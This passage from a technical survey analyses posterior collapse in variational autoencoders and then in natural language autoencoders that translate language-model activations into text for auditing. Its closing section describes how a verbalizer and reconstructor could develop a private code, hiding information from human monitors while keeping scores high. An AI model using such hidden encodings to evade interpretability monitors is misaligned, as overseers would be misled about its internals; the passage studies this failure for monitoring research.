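| Yahoo, 2 over separate dimensions, pretrained | 5.96 | 6.55 |

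With a floor of 2 nats on the total KL, the model trained on Yahoo had a KL term of almost exactly 2 nats and an estimated mutual information of 1.98 nats, so the encoder was putting information into the code. Reconstruction was still slightly worse than with no code at all. All eight Yahoo models with a floor on the total, from 2 to 9 nats, also had worse perplexity than the collapsed VAE.

With pretraining, even a small KL floor on Yahoo led to a code that improved reconstruction by more than it added to the KL term. The model's negative ELBO was 328.51, better than the collapsed model's 329.10. This suggests that a worthwhile code existed and that training with free bits alone did not find it.

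These comparisons are between separately trained models, so a weaker decoder could mask some use of the code. The shuffled-code test avoids this problem by changing the codes while keeping the decoder fixed. The test is especially important after training with a floor, because the floor largely determines the KL term, and a value well above zero is no longer evidence that the decoder uses the code.

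### Can a prior that depends on the context replace the floor?

*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* argues that some models need no minimum rate. Its model, S-JEPA, predicts numerical features of hidden image regions from the visible part of the image (the condition $c$) and a 128-dimensional code for what the visible part does not determine. A small network, the prior $p(z|c)$, learns to predict the code from $c$.

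Part of the argument is that a floor can do harm when the predictor has another source of information, because anything the code must carry beyond what the predictor can use is noise. The other part is that a learned prior can let the KL term fall without erasing the differences between codes. With a fixed prior, the term can shrink only if the encoder's distributions move towards the prior, but a learned prior can move towards them. For each condition, the best prior is the average of the encoder's distributions over all the targets that could go with that condition.

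The effect of the prior is easier to judge after splitting the KL term as before, this time for a given condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x,c)\,\|\,p(z|c))\big] = I(x;z|c) + \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|c)\,\|\,p(z|c))\big].$$

A learned prior can remove the second part, the mismatch, but not the first, the information the code adds to the condition. An empty code still has a KL term of zero, so if the predictor does equally well without the code, keeping the code informative doesn't improve the objective. A learned prior can therefore reduce the KL penalty on an informative code, but it doesn't necessarily prevent collapse. Altabaa and Lafferty's language model had a prior that depended on the prompt, and its KL term still collapsed under the standard ELBO.

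S-JEPA's experiments support leaving out the floor in that model. The researchers trained versions of it on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and measured how well a simple classifier could recognise the classes from the encoder's image features. Accuracy was 63.9 percent without a floor, 63.4 percent with a floor of 0.001 nats per dimension, and 52.5 percent with a floor of 0.1. Over 128 dimensions, a floor of 0.1 amounts to 12.8 nats, which may be far more than the predictor could use.

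However, annealing and a low KL weight may also have kept the code informative. S-JEPA raises the KL weight over the first 30 percent of training, and accuracy dropped to 54.9 percent when the weight started at its final value. That final value is only 0.01. Since the loss uses squared error, this corresponds to an exact ELBO with a noise variance of 0.005, and low noise by itself makes collapse less likely. The experiments varied the floor and the schedule but did not replace the learned prior with a fixed one, so they can't isolate the prior's contribution.

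### Which method to try first

For an ordinary text VAE, linear annealing over about 10 epochs is a sensible first attempt, because it needs only a few lines of code and most of the other methods work better with it. Training should continue at full KL weight until the KL term settles, since the code can still collapse before then. Cyclical annealing is easy to try next, though the results on Yahoo give little reason to expect much from it on longer texts.

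If the code still collapses, Li and colleagues' combination has the strongest evidence among these methods. A total floor of 4 to 6 nats, divided evenly over 32 dimensions, is a reasonable start, since perplexity changed little across the floors they tried. The floor should be chosen using the shuffled-code gap and an estimate of $\log p(x)$, because choosing by the ELBO tends to give floors that are too low. A built-in minimum rate is worth considering when a schedule or an extra round of pretraining is impractical.

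For a conditional generator, it makes sense to begin with a learned prior and annealing, and to add a floor only if the code collapses. A floor higher than the amount of information the condition leaves undetermined can only add noise. If the KL term sits at the floor and shuffling the codes makes no difference, a higher floor is unlikely to help. Getting the decoder to use the code then requires changing the decoder, the code's connection to it, or the task it performs.

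## Weakening the decoder or strengthening the code

An autoregressive decoder can work without the code because it receives the true earlier tokens, so one remedy is to hide some of them. Another is to leave the decoder unchanged and make the code easier to use, by connecting it more directly to the decoder, reducing its noise or using a KL term that training cannot lower. Hiding tokens reliably raises the KL term but often worsens the likelihood or the samples. Strengthening the code keeps the decoder strong, but there is less evidence that it works.

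### Word dropout

Bowman and colleagues weaken the decoder with word dropout. During training, they replace a random share of the earlier words in the decoder's input with a generic "unknown" token. The keep rate $k$ is the share of words not replaced.

The ten-token texts that are all As or all Bs show why this helps. Without a code, the decoder has to guess a token only when every earlier token is hidden, which at position $t$ has probability $(1-k)^{t-1}$. Each guess takes one bit, so the expected total is

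$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}(1-k)^{t-1}.$$

| Keep rate | Bits without the code | Bits with the code | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 1 | 9.0 |

At a keep rate of 0, the decoder has no information about the words it has produced so far except their number. Bowman and colleagues tested this extreme on the Penn Treebank. The table gives test losses in nats per sentence, and the VAE's loss includes its KL term.

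| Decoder | Loss, no code | Loss, VAE | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees earlier words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Sees no words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

For the decoder that sees no words, the code cut the reconstruction loss from 135 to 110 nats and added 15 nats of KL, a net improvement of 10 nats. The result was still 25 nats worse than an ordinary language model. The code held only a small part of the sentence even here, and Bowman and colleagues could not train any model whose KL term was larger than its reconstruction loss.

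Intermediate keep rates are more practical. On sentences from e-books, as the keep rate went down, the KL term rose, the likelihood fell somewhat, and samples improved at first and then got worse. With 75 percent of words kept, a random code produced a specific, grammatical sentence about someone following a man to the door. At 50 percent the sample repeated "once again", and at 0 percent it was ungrammatical ("i i hear some of of of").

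The decoder saw every word again at test time, except when the keep rate was 0. Word dropout can therefore weaken the decoder during training while leaving it the full context in use. Ordinary dropout, applied to the numbers that represent each word, did not help the model use the code.

### Decoders with a limited window

Another way to weaken the decoder is to show it only the most recent tokens. This helps when a token depends on distant ones, but it wouldn't help with the texts of all As or all Bs, because a single earlier token gives away the rest. Suppose a text has ten tokens, where the first nine are coin flips and the last repeats the first. If the decoder sees all earlier tokens, the total, including any code, is 9 bits whether or not a code gives the first token. If it sees only the last eight, the total is 10 bits without the code and 9 with it. A short window therefore moves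 long-range information into the code and leaves short-range information to the decoder.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Variational Autoencoders for Text Modeling using Dilated Convolutions*, varied the window systematically. Their decoder was a convolutional network, in which each layer combines a few positions from the layer below. Dilation spaces those positions apart, so that a few layers can cover a long stretch of text. With filters of width $w$ and a dilation of $d_i$ in layer $i$, the window is

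$$(w-1)\sum_i d_i + 1.$$

Filters of width 3 with dilations of 1, 2 and 4 give a window of 15 tokens. Adding layers with dilations of 8 and 16 extends it to 63. A second set of these five layers extends it to 125, and a third to 187.

The table shows results on Yahoo texts, in nats per text. The last column is the drop in reconstruction loss compared with the same decoder trained without a code. All the VAEs also used KL annealing.

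| Window | Loss, no code | Loss, VAE | KL term | Drop in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 345.3 | 337.8 | 13.3 | 20.8 |
| 63 | 338.3 | 336.2 | 11.8 | 13.9 |
| 125 | 335.4 | 333.9 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 187 | 336.5 | 336.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Recurrent network | 334.9 | 342.1 | 0.0 | −7.2 |

The KL term fell steadily as the window grew, and the code's net benefit shrank from 7.5 nats to nothing. On Yelp reviews, the KL term also fell, from 9.4 to 6.9, 6.4 and 2.7 nats. The best compromise on Yahoo was a window of 125 tokens, where the VAE beat the recurrent language model by 1.0 nat. Starting from a pretrained encoder increased the margin to 2.8 nats and the KL term to 10.0.

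Context is probably only part of the explanation. Yahoo texts average 78 words, so windows of 125 and 187 tokens both cover a typical text, yet the KL term fell from 6.7 nats with the smaller window to 0.7 with the larger. The model with the larger window is also deeper, which may have made the code harder to learn or easier to replace.

The VAEs' advantage over language models also depends on a weak baseline. Long and colleagues' plain language model later scored 328.0 on very similar Yahoo texts, better than any of these VAEs. Limiting the decoder's window clearly makes it use the code, but the result may not be better than a well-trained decoder with full context.

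Yang and colleagues also measured how well the codes could be used to sort Yahoo texts into ten topics, given 500 labelled examples. Accuracy was 65.5 percent with a window of 15, 64.6 percent with 63 and 57.2 percent with 125, while the likelihood improved as the window grew. The model with a recurrent decoder reached only 51.9 percent, even though its KL term was 9.3 nats, compared with 7.2 nats for the model with a window of 63.

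### Choosing what an image code holds

Chen and colleagues control what the code contains by limiting which pixels the decoder can use. Their image decoder is a PixelCNN that predicts each pixel from the code and a small patch of nearby pixels. The patch is enough to predict texture but not larger shapes, so the code has to supply those.

On handwritten digits, the code held 19.2 bits per image with this decoder and 37.3 bits with one that predicts every pixel independently. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt digits from the smaller codes, the digits kept their overall shape, but details such as stroke width sometimes changed.

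This did not make the likelihood worse. On one version of the digit data, the model's loss was 79.03 nats, compared with 79.30 for a similar VAE with independent pixels and 79.20 for PixelRNN, an autoregressive model without a code. Without the code, the small-window PixelCNN's loss rose from 90.98 to 95.02 nats on OMNIGLOT and from 77.36 to 89.26 on a set of object silhouettes. Part of this success is due to a learned prior more flexible than a Gaussian, and training also used free bits.

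Even with a small window, the code may leave out information the designer wants it to hold. On OMNIGLOT, some rebuilt characters no longer matched the original character, because small patches carry more of the meaning there than in digits. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the codes often left out colour, which nearby pixels predict well. When Chen and colleagues gave the decoder only a greyscale version of its window, the rebuilt objects kept more of their colour and were generally easier to recognise. Withholding one kind of information from the decoder can therefore work better than shrinking its whole window.

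### Skip connections from the code

In a deep decoder, the code usually enters at the first layer and can fade on its way to the output. Dieng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding Latent Variable Collapse with Generative Skip Models*, feed it into every layer. If $h^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$ and $f_l$ is that layer's usual computation, the next output is

$$h^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(W_l^{(h)} f_l(h^{(l)}) + W_l^{(z)} z\big),$$

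where $W_l^{(h)}$ and $W_l^{(z)}$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, not a standard deviation. The decoder loses nothing and the objective is still the ELBO.

Dieng and colleagues offer a proof that a decoder with skip connections has at least as much mutual information between code and data as the same decoder without them. This cannot hold for every choice of weights, because if a layer's output is already $z$, a skip connection that subtracts $z$ removes the code entirely. Their weaker claim, that for any VAE there is some skip version with at least as much mutual information, holds, but it does not mean that training will find that version. The skip weights can end up close to zero, and where a useful code and an empty one give the same ELBO, a shorter path from code to output doesn't make the useful one score higher.

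The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On handwritten digits, skip connections raised both the KL term and the mutual information, and the advantage grew with deeper decoders. With a nine-layer PixelCNN as the decoder, the skip model's codes formed clusters for seven of the ten digits, while a standard VAE's codes showed no useful grouping. Dieng and colleagues report similar likelihoods for both models.

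A PixelCNN that sees earlier pixels can therefore use the code more when it has a direct path to the code. This may not hold for text, because Bowman and colleagues had already tried feeding the code to their recurrent decoder at every word and noticed little difference. Skip connections are most likely to help when the code's signal weakens because the network is deep.

### Discrete codes with a constant KL term

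The minimum-rate method in *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* leaves the decoder at full strength and makes an empty code pay part of the KL term anyway. A discrete code can go further and make the KL term the same for every code. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, do this with the vector-quantised VAE, or VQ-VAE:

1. The model keeps a codebook of $K$ learned vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$.
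2. The encoder turns the input into a vector $z_e(x)$.
3. The model finds the nearest codebook vector, $k = \arg\min_j \|z_e(x) - e_j\|$, and passes $e_k$ to the decoder.

The encoder's distribution puts all its probability on one entry, and the prior used during training gives each entry probability $1/K$. The KL term is therefore always $\log K$, a constant that doesn't affect training.

In the example of all As or all Bs, a codebook with two entries has a KL term of 1 bit whether or not the code is useful. For the decoder that sees earlier tokens, the total is 2 bits with an empty code and 1 bit with a code that identifies the letter, so the two no longer tie, even though the decoder is as strong as before.

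Choosing the nearest codebook vector has no useful gradient, so van den Oord and colleagues copy the gradient at the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output. Two more loss terms pull the chosen vector and the encoder's output towards each other.

They tested the method with a strong decoder on frames from DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment. A first VQ-VAE reduced each frame to a 21 by 21 grid of codes. A second compressed that grid into three codes with 512 possible values each, or 27 bits in total, and rebuilt the grid with a PixelCNN decoder. The rebuilt frames kept much of the room's layout and the nearby walls, while the decoder made up the fine texture. The decoder must have used the 27 bits, because it could not have matched the layout of particular rooms without them.

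This is good evidence that a strong decoder can use a discrete code, though the evidence is pictures rather than likelihoods. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, with a decoder that predicts pixels independently, the VQ-VAE scored 4.67 bits per dimension, modestly worse than a continuous VAE's 4.51. Generating new images also requires training a second model afterwards to learn which codes occur together.

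### Unused codebook entries

A constant KL term does not guarantee an informative code. The encoder is deterministic, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the codes it chooses, $H(z)$, and the KL term splits into

$$\log K = H(z) + \big(\log K - H(z)\big).$$

The second part is the mismatch with the uniform prior. If an encoder uses 64 of 512 entries equally often, the code carries 6 bits and the other 3 are mismatch. If it sends every input to the same entry, the KL term is still 9 bits, but the code carries no information about the input.

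Unused entries are a different failure from a decoder that ignores its code, because the decoder may depend heavily on the 64 entries that the encoder does use. Entries can stay unused because training moves a codebook vector only when it is the nearest one to some input. *MacTok* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor codebook use to the copied gradient.

Newer designs can keep most of a large codebook in use. *PyraTok* (Susladkar, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), a video model, replaces learned vectors with fixed binary patterns and reportedly uses up to 95 percent of about 48,000 entries. Leaving 5 percent idle reduces the maximum information per code by only 0.07 bits. But an entry counts as used even if it appears very rarely, so the entropy of the codes is more informative than the percentage used.

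### Reducing the noise in the code

Demisse argues that a strong decoder bypasses the code when the noise added by sampling exceeds the signal. In a Gaussian code, the signal in dimension $i$ is the variation of the encoder's means across inputs, with variance $S_i$, and the noise has variance $\sigma_i^2$. The information that gets through is approximately

$$I(x;z_i) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log\Big(1 + \frac{S_i}{\sigma_i^2}\Big).$$

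The KL term pushes $\sigma_i$ towards 1. As $\sigma_i$ rises, the decoder gets less information from dimension $i$, so the reconstruction term resists the increase less. If this resistance weakens faster than the KL term's push, the dimension collapses. Demisse expects autoregressive decoders to be especially prone to this.

The λ-VAE changes only the sampling step:

$$z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i^{\lambda}\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \lambda \ge 1.$$

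The KL term still uses the original $\sigma_i$. For example, if a dimension has $\sigma_i = 0.9$ and its means have variance 0.19, its codes match the prior on average before the change.

| Quantity | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance at the decoder | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Information in the dimension, in nats | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| KL term in the loss, in nats | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| KL term for the codes actually sampled, in nats | 0.11 | 0.30 |

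The decoder gets twice the information, but the loss does not include the extra KL. In effect, this reduces the penalty for using the code, much as a lower KL weight would, though Demisse presents the method as leaving the objective unchanged.

The discount also affects the reported likelihoods. On CIFAR-10 with independent pixels, the λ-VAE scored 4.314 bits per dimension against 4.645 for a standard VAE. Demisse's formula for $\lambda$ reduces the noise to a standard deviation of about 0.03 in that experiment, and the average $\lambda$ was 3.14. If $\lambda$ were 3.14 in every dimension, the missing KL would be roughly 0.55 bits per dimension, more than the improvement of 0.33.

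The PixelCNN comparison described earlier is more convincing evidence that the decoder uses the code: 378 of the standard VAE's 512 dimensions collapsed, and none of the λ-VAE's did. Demisse also measured how strongly the decoder's log probability responds to small changes in each code dimension. The summed response was 75.0 for the λ-VAE and 12.1 for the standard model. Demisse gives these figures in nats, but they are gradients, not amounts of information. Together with the λ-VAE's more faithful reconstructions, they indicate that a full-strength PixelCNN will use a code if the code has little noise and the KL term is reduced.

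They do not show that noise is the basic cause of collapse. The one-bit code for the all-A and all-B texts can be noiseless, and the ELBO is still the same with or without it when the decoder is given earlier tokens.

Too little noise also harms generation. On OMNIGLOT, Demisse compared images generated from random codes using an ELBO-based score, where higher is better. A moderate setting scored −1,776, the best of the models compared. A more aggressive one reconstructed better but scored −2,167, because its codes had drifted from the prior.

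### Masking the encoder's input

Word dropout hides data from the decoder, but MacTok hides it from the encoder. Zeng and colleagues built MacTok to compress an image into 64 or 128 short vectors for an image generator. During training they hide up to 70 percent of the image patches. Half of the time they choose the patches at random, and the rest of the time they choose the ones that a pretrained vision model marks as most important. The decoder must still rebuild the complete image.

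The plain VAE collapsed under strong compression. Hiding some code vectors only delayed collapse, while hiding image patches kept the KL term stable throughout training.

Zeng and colleagues explain this by arguing that masking makes an empty code more harmful, because the decoder then has to guess the hidden regions. But their decoder receives only the code and some learned vectors that are the same for every image, so its loss with an empty code doesn't depend on how much of the input the encoder sees. Masking also limits what an informative code can contain. By their own comparison of the two losses, it should therefore slightly reduce the advantage of an informative code over an empty one, so the benefit more likely comes from how masking changes training.

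Hiding more patches made reconstruction only slightly worse. Zeng and colleagues measured this with a distance between image statistics, where lower is better. As the maximum share of hidden patches rose from 40 to 80 percent, the distance for rebuilt images rose from 0.49 to 0.59. For newly generated images, it fell from 15.49 to 14.59 at 70 percent, then rose to 14.92 at 80 percent. Training the decoder for another ten epochs on unmasked images, with the encoder fixed, lowered the final model's reconstruction distance from 0.57 to 0.43.

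MacTok therefore provides little evidence about decoders that see earlier pixels or words. Masking the encoder's input could make the code even easier for such a decoder to ignore, because the decoder would still see the true data hidden from the encoder.

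## How a natural language autoencoder works and where it could collapse

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one language model, the verbalizer, as its encoder and another, the reconstructor, as its decoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the design in May 2026. The reconstructor receives no part of the activation it has to rebuild, so the text is its only source of information. This should make an NLA less prone to collapse than its use of two large language models might suggest, given how easily text decoders ignore a vector.

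### From an activation to a text and back

Both parts start as copies of the target model, the language model whose activations the researchers want to understand. The target model itself stays frozen. Each NLA covers a single layer $l$, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. One round trip has five steps:

1. The target model processes a text. The researchers take its layer-$l$ activation at one token and rescale it to length 1. Call the result $h$.
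2. They insert $h$ into the verbalizer's prompt, which asks for an explanation of a vector and contains a placeholder token. A language model normally turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Here $h$, multiplied by a fixed constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding.
3. The verbalizer writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short snippets, drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities.
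4. The reconstructor, which keeps only the first $l$ layers of the target model, reads $z$ inside another fixed prompt.
5. A learned affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token of that prompt into the reconstruction $\hat h$.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain why the affine map is necessary in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The reconstructor's own activation represents its state after processing a description, while $h$ represents the target model's state partway through the original text. These states lie in different regions of the same space, and the map transforms one region into the other.

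The constant in step 2 affects how much of the activation gets through to the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbalizer on correct pairs of activations and texts, and again on randomly matched pairs, then keep the constant that gives the largest gap in final loss between the two runs. This resembles a shuffled-code test for the encoder, because a gap of zero would mean that the verbalizer ignores the activation.

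### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|h)}\big[\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2\big],$$

where $q(z|h)$ is the verbalizer's distribution over texts. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\big[\|h - \bar h\|^2\big]},$$

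where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. If guessing the mean leaves a squared error of 0.50 and the NLA reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Many implementations also rescale the reconstruction to the length of the activation. The squared error is then $2(1 - \cos(h, \hat h))$, which depends only on the directions of the two vectors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula up to a choice of scale. With rescaling, a reconstructor cannot output the mean exactly, because the mean of many vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. In the example, the best fixed guess of length 1 leaves an error of 0.59, which is an FVE of −0.17. A reconstructor that ignores the text therefore has an FVE of 0 at best.

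### Warm start and joint training

The verbalizer initially produces nonsense because it has never received a layer-$l$ activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and describes, in up to 200 words, the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this description from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict that activation from the description. After this stage, the FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

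Joint training then improves both parts without further descriptions from Claude. Each step works as follows:

1. For every activation in a batch, the verbalizer writes a group of different texts.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each text. The reward for a text is minus its squared error.
3. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write the texts that scored above their group's average, and less likely to write the others. This method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. A KL penalty limits how far the verbalizer can move from a reference model.
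4. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, with the new texts as inputs and the original activations as targets.

Step 3 uses reinforcement learning because the code consists of separate words. A VAE can pass gradients from the decoder to the encoder through $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i$. Gradients can't pass through a sampled word, because a small change in the verbalizer's weights either leaves the word unchanged or replaces it with another. The verbalizer therefore learns from one score for each text, while the reconstructor gets an exact gradient.

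The Claude NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, and each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, joint training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports a similar result, with the FVE rising from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that as of December 2026 researchers commonly use NLAs to audit models before release. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing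 need for monitors that inspect activations directly.

### The parts of a VAE in an NLA

Most parts of an NLA have a counterpart in the variational autoencoder:

| VAE | NLA |
|---|---|
| Input $x$ | Activation $h$ |
| Encoder $q(z \mid x)$ | Verbalizer $q(z \mid h)$ |
| Code, a vector | Explanation, a text |
| Gaussian noise in the code | Random choice of each token |
| Decoder $p(x \mid z)$ | Reconstructor |
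| Reconstruction term | Minus the squared error |
| Prior $p(z)$ | Reference model, if it does not see the activation |
| KL term | KL penalty, under the same condition |

The autoregressive language model is the decoder in a text VAE, but in an NLA it is the encoder, which writes the text. The NLA's decoder outputs the whole activation at once.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, make the link to the ELBO precise. For vectors of length 1, the reward equals $2\,\hat h \cdot h - 2$. Up to scale and a constant, this is the log-likelihood of a distribution over directions centred on $\hat h$. A log-likelihood of this kind also sets a lower limit on the information in the text:

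$$I(h;z) \;\ge\; H(h) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(h|z)\big],$$

where $H(h)$ is the entropy of the activations, which training can't change. Better reconstruction therefore guarantees a more informative text. A text VAE with a strong decoder offers no such guarantee in practice.

### Why ignoring the text gains nothing

For a given text, the reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the activations that could have produced it, $\mathbb{E}[h|z]$. If the reconstructor is free to output this average, the total variance splits into the part the text explains and the part it leaves over, and the best possible score is

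$$\mathrm{FVE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\|\mathbb{E}[h|z] - \bar h\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_h\big[\|h - \bar h\|^2\big]}.$$

This fraction is zero only if the average activation is the same for every text. If the average differs between texts, a reconstructor that uses the text has a lower error than one that ignores it.

The reconstructor is like the decoder in the example of all-A or all-B texts that predicts each token without seeing the others. Although the reconstructor is a large and capable network, it isn't a strong decoder in the sense used here, because it can't predict an activation without the explanation.

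The verbalizer can still fail by ignoring its activation and writing fluent text about something else. The reconstructor could then do no better than predicting the mean, so the FVE would again be 0. Training can correct this failure if the reconstructor can already use some texts to reconstruct activations, because one of several random texts will usually fit the activation a little better than the rest, and GRPO makes that text more likely.

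Training loses its reward signal only when the reconstructor also gives the same output for every text. All the texts in a group then earn the same reward, so none is above average and only the KL penalty can still change the verbalizer. The warm start keeps training away from this state because the verbalizer and reconstructor begin with a shared set of meanings and an FVE well above 0. Its role is similar to that of the pretrained encoder that Li and colleagues combined with free bits.

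An encoder that lags behind its decoder is also less dangerous here than in a text VAE. The verbalizer probably does lag, since it learns from noisy scores, but this should slow training rather than encourage collapse. A text VAE's decoder can respond to a lag by ignoring the code, as He and colleagues found, whereas a reconstructor that ignored the text would do no better than a fixed guess.

Early experiments are consistent with this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the warm start, the text in some runs became more garbled as the FVE rose. The reconstructor was getting more information from the text, although people could no longer read it.

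Some information can still drop out of the text, because information lowers the squared error only if it changes the average of the activations that fit the text. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. A text that narrows the choice to left or right contains one bit of information, but the average of those two activations is zero, the same as the average of all four. The best possible reconstruction therefore doesn't improve, and training doesn't favor keeping that bit. This is closer to selective collapse than to full collapse, and it could happen even when FVE is high.

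### What the KL penalty charges for

The remaining way for collapse to pay is through the KL penalty, and here the choice of reference model matters. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, the reference is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start, as Šekrst and Geld explain. Lek and colleagues likewise use the supervised verbalizer, and Bazzani and Mossing use the checkpoint from which each run starts. Write this reference as $q_0(z|h)$. Given the same prompt, it has the activation in view too, and the penalty is

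$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|h)\,\|\,q_0(z|h))\big].$$

This quantity is not a rate, because it is zero when the verbalizer writes exactly as it did after the warm start, even though those texts were already informative enough for an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, developed a similar system independently, with a different reference. (Chalnev calls the verbalizer the decoder and the reconstructor the encoder.) The system explains activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its penalty compares the verbalizer with the original Qwen3-8B, without any fine-tuning, on the generated text alone. The original model sees neither the verbalizer's prompt nor the activation, so its distribution $p_0(z)$ is the same for every activation. It is a prior in the VAE sense, and the penalty splits in the same way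 as the KL term of a VAE:

$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|h)\,\|\,p_0(z))\big] = I(h;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big).$$

The penalty is therefore a true rate term. It penalizes all the information in the text and any difference between the verbalizer's usual style and ordinary text.

A made-up example shows how the two penalties differ. Suppose half the activations come from texts about cats and half from texts about dogs, and the verbalizer writes a single word, "cat" or "dog". After the warm start, it chooses the right word 90 percent of the time. The original model, which doesn't see the activation, writes each word half the time. All values are in nats.

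| Verbalizer | Information in the text | Penalty towards warm-started verbalizer | Penalty towards original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a word at random | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Right 90 percent of the time | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Always right | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The verbalizer that picks at random has the lowest penalty when the reference is the original model and the highest when the reference is the warm-started one. The usual NLA penalty uses the warm-started reference, so it works against collapse. If the reconstructor temporarily stopped using the text, this penalty would pull the verbalizer back towards informative texts, from which the reconstructor could learn again. Chalnev's penalty uses the original model, so it would pull the verbalizer towards text that has nothing to do with the activation.

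Some information still incurs a penalty when the reference is warm-started. The verbalizer that is always right has a penalty of 0.11 nats because it is more accurate than the reference.

### When a rate penalty would cause collapse

Under a true rate penalty, whether the text survives depends on the penalty's weight. The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that using the text reduces the squared error by 0.35 and adds 70 nats to the KL term, about half a nat per token for a text of 150 tokens. With weight $w$, the text is worth keeping if

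$$0.35 > 70\,w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w < 0.005.$$

At weights above 0.005, an empty code gives a better total. The verbalizer would still produce text, but it would be whatever the original model tends to write when given no context, much as Bowman and colleagues' decoder produced typical lines of dialogue for any code.

The text would probably lose its details before it became empty. Suppose the verbalizer can also write a text that gives only the topic, and that this text reduces the error by 0.15 and adds 10 nats. The table shows each text's net benefit, which is the reduction in error minus the penalty.

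| Weight | Full text | Topic only | Empty code | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0 | Full text |
| 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0 | Topic only |
| 0.01 | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | Topic only |
| 0.02 | −1.05 | −0.05 | 0 | Empty code |

The details reduce the error by a further 0.20 and add 60 nats, so they stop being worthwhile above a weight of about 0.0033. Between 0.0033 and 0.015, training would favour a text that gives the topic correctly but leaves out the details. The FVE would be lower but still well above 0.

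Published KL coefficients can't be compared directly with these weights because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Bazzani and Mossing's coefficient of 0.01 is nominally twice the break-even weight, but if GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation $s$, as it usually does, the coefficient acts like a weight of $0.01\,s$ on the original squared error.

We can roughly estimate $s$ from one of their settings. Late in training they added a second reward, for accurate claims, and limited it to between −0.0213 and 0.0213 so that it would account for about half the variance in reward. The standard deviation of the reconstruction reward was therefore probably no more than about 0.02, and the effective weight no more than about 0.0002. At that weight, even a true rate penalty on the 70-nat text would be 0.014, far less than the 0.35 the text gains.

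A rate penalty could therefore cause collapse, but only with a much larger coefficient than this. Chalnev's results are consistent with this, although the post doesn't give the coefficient. The objective included a rate term, and the code did not collapse. Chalnev generated a text for each of 1,000 activations, passed it through the reconstructor and looked for the original activation nearest to the output. This was the correct one 95.7 percent of the time. By Fano's inequality, which relates the accuracy of guesses to information, the texts must contain at least 6.4 nats about which activation they came from.

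### Private codes and copied input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected two other failures, steganography and input inversion. Both can raise the FVE, so neither would show up as poor reconstruction.

Steganography means that the verbalizer and reconstructor develop a private code. The loss does not require the text to be readable or its words to have their ordinary meanings. If the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the reconstructions would be exactly as good as before, but a person who read the texts in the ordinary way would be wrong about every cat and dog. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that consistently relabelling the texts changes no reconstruction score if the reconstructor undoes the relabelling.

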